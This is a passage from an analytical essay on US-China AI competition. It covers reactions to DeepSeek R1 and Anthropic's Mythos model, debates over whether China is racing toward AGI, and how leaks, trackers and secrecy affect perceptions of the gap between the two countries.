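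Biden's order had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Trump revoked it on the day R1 came out, so the model can't have been his reason. But David Sacks, quoted in Transformer, said afterwards that R1 showed Trump was right, because the order had "hamstrung" American companies without regard to whether China would do the same. Amodei, too, used DeepSeek's success to argue for export controls he already supported.

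R1 had a large effect on share prices and gave people new arguments for old policies. No one has directly measured whether it made any laboratory train models faster or test them less. To find out, researchers would need the laboratories' internal schedules from before and after the release.

### Mythos as seen from China

China was alarmed in turn in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws by itself. Anthropic withheld the model from the public but let selected organisations, none of them Chinese companies, use it to strengthen their defences under a scheme called Project Glasswing.

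Chinese technology media mostly believed Anthropic's claims about its Mythos model, according to ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, although some people in China call Claude "anti-China AI". China-based analysts at the consultancy IDC worried more about exclusion from Glasswing than about the model itself. Chinese banks, power companies and hospitals use much of the software in which Mythos had found serious flaws. Glasswing members would learn of the flaws and fix them early, while Chinese companies would have to find them on their own.

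Other Chinese experts wanted China to build an equivalent of Mythos. *Mutually assured disruption?* (Shen, 2026) reports that Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" and said a Chinese version would deter attacks as nuclear weapons do. Li, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing think tank, argued in *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* (2026) that the model made technological independence more urgent.

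The Next Web's *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that, by August, Chinese officials privately feared the United States would use Mythos as a weapon and were drafting sanctions in case Washington acted first. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in an official journal as serious risks to Chinese infrastructure. Stan (2026) notes in *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* that Chen gave no example of an attack.

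It is hard to tell whether any of this sped up Chinese AI. Technological independence was official Chinese policy long before Mythos, and Zhou's company sells the kind of protection he was calling for. *Chinese Tech Giants and Academic Institutions Mobilize Against AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026) describes security firms and universities building AI agents to counter the new threat, but some of that work may have begun earlier.

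The news also made some officials more cautious. In July Reuters reported that regulators were considering limits on foreign access to China's best models, and Xi Jinping said in a speech that AI must always remain under human control. But Moonshot released Kimi K3 that month without any obvious official scrutiny.

An earlier episode gives better evidence that news of an American lead changed Chinese policy. In 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared, Chinese companies held back models for three to six months while regulators wrote rules and approved the first applications, according to Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. *China is falling behind US in AI race, Chinese premier warned* (Mendoza, 2024) reports that in early 2024 researchers warned Premier Li Qiang that China was falling behind and relied on American models. On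 a visit to developers, Li promised them a more relaxed environment.

Sheehan attributed the change partly to fear of falling behind and partly to China's weak economy. The approvals later became more like registration, which probably let companies release models sooner. But most of the required testing concerned political and social content, so lighter rules didn't necessarily make the models more dangerous.

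### Why evidence of a lead doesn't end the fear

Qian writes that many people in Washington are still "living in the DeepSeek shock". They see that Chinese models trail on benchmarks but suspect China has a hidden advantage. Qian groups their arguments into six beliefs about China's talent, electricity, data, commercial success, open-weight models and spread of AI through the economy. She argues that these beliefs survive because people mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements, resources for useful capabilities, and single examples for the whole picture.

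Her discussion of talent shows how a few examples can mislead. Some famous researchers have returned from the United States, including Yang Zhilin, who runs Moonshot, and Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist. But of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Chinese talent made up 35.7 per cent of the top AI researchers in the United States that year. Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of American salaries, and DeepSeek had a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic at the end of 2025.

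These numbers are good evidence against a mass return. They don't rule out growth in the number of researchers who train in China and never leave, and DeepSeek's success owes a lot to such people. A nervous official might also be alarmed that a company with a twentieth of Anthropic's staff is only months behind.

People mistake data for capability when they assume that China's surveillance system gives its developers more training material. Raw data is useful mainly for pretraining, and Chinese and American laboratories pretrain on largely the same internet data. Only about 1.1 per cent of web content is in Chinese, and platforms such as WeChat block other companies' data collectors.

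Progress increasingly comes from post-training, the later stage in which a model learns particular skills. Qian cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training's share of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute rose from about 5 per cent in early 2024 to a projected 55 per cent by late 2026, while pretraining's share fell from 67 to 7 per cent. Surveillance footage can't easily replace the specialised data that post-training needs, and Chinese laboratories still buy such data. Pretraining may matter more than its 7 per cent share suggests, since Anthropic thought it important enough to postpone in November.

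Qian concludes that the fear is more psychological than factual, and that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI. Her evidence that the fear is psychological is mostly what people told her and which policies they support. Some of the fear is also reasonable, since a person can accept every benchmark score and still worry that China will steal a model, pool its chips or reach AI-driven research first. But people who suspect a hidden advantage can explain away almost any evidence that it doesn't exist, like the Air Force officers who kept predicting hundreds of Soviet missiles.

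### Is China racing to superintelligence?

While Qian questions how close China is, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge, questions whether China is in the race that Americans describe. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his argument at length. He writes that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, but the stronger versions of the US-China race story come almost entirely from the West. He adds that many of the people who spread this story benefit from the investment and lighter rules it helps to justify. He thinks the real race to AGI is mainly between American companies.

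One of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors sets out the evidence in Transformer. The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national AI plan, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The latest five-year plan says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The country's main planning body compares AI to electricity and the steam engine, which many countries can use at once. Beijing also hasn't pooled the country's compute into one project, which a serious state attempt to build AGI would require.

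The same article gives an early example of a company using the story to its advantage. In 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep pace. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch.

Some Chinese scholars also reject the idea of a race with one winner. Huang Ping of the Chinese University of Hong Kong thinks China should aim for rough parity with the United States, according to Sinification's *China's AI Path and the Needham Question*.

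The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. RUSI's *What Would a 'Sputnik Moment' for US–China AI Competition Look Like?* treats DeepSeek's focus on AGI as an exception in China's AI industry, but several Chinese companies now release models close to the frontier.

Beijing also treats AI as a strategic technology. Early in 2025 the state-owned Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) for the AI industry, and Reuters reported that the authorities had told leading AI figures to avoid travelling to the United States. The bank's money is for the whole industry, from chips to robots, rather than for superintelligence specifically. Transformer contrasts Zhipu's total funding of about $2 billion with Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI, but given the size of the bank's commitment, Zhipu's funding is a poor measure of what China could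 spend.

Choyleva points out in *China is betting on spreading AI* that wide use and frontier research also support each other. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di likens the American pursuit of AGI to a quest for divine enlightenment, but also wants Beijing to use subsidies and diplomatic pressure to spread Chinese AI abroad. Chinese leaders also have their own long-standing reason to fear second place, which Asterisk traces to a saying that Mao Zedong adapted from Stalin: "those who fall behind get beaten".

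Ó hÉigeartaigh is probably right that China has no crash programme to reach superintelligence first, although a secret one wouldn't appear in public plans. China can still be competing without such a programme. A Chinese company that keeps matching American models several months later puts commercial pressure on the American developers, whether or not AGI is a goal in China's five-year plan.

### Could the story make itself true?

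Transformer and Rendall et al. both warn that talk of a race could push China into one. For example, American chip restrictions and declarations of dominance could convince Chinese leaders that they must build powerful AI themselves.

Some evidence supports parts of this chain. The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, just before a large AI conference in Shanghai, and declared a race for "global dominance" in the plan's first line. Samm Sacks, who was there for the conference, recalls a Chinese participant saying that this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. According to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University predicts that more American pressure on Chinese models would backfire. She thinks Chinese developers would stop chasing America's closed models and compete by building a worldwide system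 of open ones.

If the prophecy were coming fully true, Beijing would probably make AGI an explicit goal and concentrate its chips. It has done neither in public. China's response to Mythos looks more like a race, but Zhou and Chen were reacting to a model that exists, and correcting American exaggerations about China wouldn't have made it less alarming to Beijing.

### Leaks, disclosures, tests and trackers

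Press leaks can shorten the observation lag, because they reveal things that a company or government hasn't announced. Fortune, for example, obtained documents about a new class of Anthropic model, larger than the company's previous best. Leaks tend to show whether something exists, but readers still have to guess how powerful or advanced it is, because they can't test a leaked model or know what the source left out. A leak may also be deliberate. Bloomberg's unnamed sources on the possible Chinese sanctions may have wanted Washington to hear of them.

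Companies can give exact figures about their own models, but they choose which ones to publish. DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure was accurate in its original context but misleading in most headlines. Admissions of weakness are easier to believe, such as DeepSeek's estimate, reported by Fortune (2026), that its V4 model was three to six months behind the best in the world.

Warnings from a company meet more suspicion. Liu Shaoshan, an AI researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, said in the Global Times article *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* that technology companies have strong incentives to make AI seem more powerful and dangerous than it is. He said a company is worth more if it looks like "strategic infrastructure". Chinese officials nevertheless took Anthropic's account of Mythos seriously. They seem to believe what American companies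 say about their models' abilities, but not their stated reasons for wanting a slowdown.

A government laboratory can run its own tests on a foreign model, but only if the company makes the model available. The American centre CAISI put V4 Pro, a version of DeepSeek's V4, about eight months behind, a larger gap than the company's own estimate. Part of the difference may come from the choice of tests, and CAISI belongs to a government with an interest in the result. Other researchers can still check its tests, whereas Chen's article named two American models without giving evidence.

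Independent trackers such as Epoch AI apply the same method to every country and update it regularly, which makes single headlines easier to judge. They are good at comparing released models but much weaker on compute. Irene Zhang writes in the ChinaTalk article *China's Mythos Moment* that nobody has a high-confidence estimate of how much AI compute China has. Satellites can photograph a data centre, but they can't show the chips inside or how heavily its owner uses them. A training run would also be easy to hide among the many ordinary ones.

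A country may find it harder to hide its AI researchers than its chips. Zhang notes that China has few star AI researchers, and that they form a close circle and often have experience abroad. If several of them suddenly stopped publishing and travelling, outsiders might suspect a secret project. British agents judged Germany's bomb project correctly, partly by following Heisenberg's movements.

### Does accurate tracking calm anyone?

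In the models of a single race, a leader that sees a wide gap becomes more careful. So far American officials haven't behaved this way. The best-known index has shown an American lead since it began, but Qian finds that the fear of China has persisted. One strong release can also affect opinion more than months of steady measurement. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, ChinaTalk's Aqib Zakaria said in *Kimi and Xi* that "everyone in the US AI community is a little bit afraid". Until then, he had thought the United States was pulling further ahead.

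In China, accurate news of the same American lead helped loosen regulation in 2024. Tracking a rival's projects can therefore provoke the follower without reassuring the leader. No measured gap could satisfy both sides, because Huang would be content with rough parity, whereas Amodei wants the American lead to be as large as possible.

Nobody has directly measured how tracking rivals' projects affects developers' choices. Researchers could give some managers at AI companies accurate estimates of the gap between rivals, withhold the estimates from others, and ask both groups how long they would test a new model. The managers' answers might differ from what they would actually do.

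Players in the AI race experiment tended to copy each other's safe moves as well as unsafe ones, so reports on how carefully a rival works might calm people more than reports on how strong it is. But trackers publish far more about capabilities than about testing or pauses.

### What secrecy would cost

If reports of strong models provoke rivals, governments might want to hide those models. A writer for the Chinese outlet Founder Park expects companies to become more secretive anyway. The writer argues that once companies stop selling their best models, competitors won't be able to distil them or even find out how they work. That would slow followers down, but it would also lengthen the observation lag, and two countries can't pace together if each fears that the other is secretly racing.

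Secrecy would also make a limit on compute harder to verify, because inspectors need to know how much each country had at the start. Suppose outsiders think China has 100 units of compute, but the true figure could be anywhere from 70 to 130. A hidden project using 20 units would fit within that margin of error, and inspectors who found no sign of it could not rule it out. American officials would then have to plan for the higher figure, as they did with Soviet missiles before they had satellite photographs.

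More secrecy would also reduce trust. Rendall and colleagues warn that AI is so hard to count that two countries could enter a conflict, each expecting to win. Secrecy would make such mistakes more likely.

Developers can keep a model's weights and training methods secret while revealing what it can do and how they tested it. Anthropic did much of this with Mythos, and the announcement gave companies around the world time to prepare for similar models. The announcement still alarmed China, largely because Chinese organisations couldn't use the model to defend themselves. Anthropic and its partners could reduce that fear without sharing the model by ensuring that Chinese hospitals and power companies get fixes for each software flaw the model finds as soon as everyone else does.
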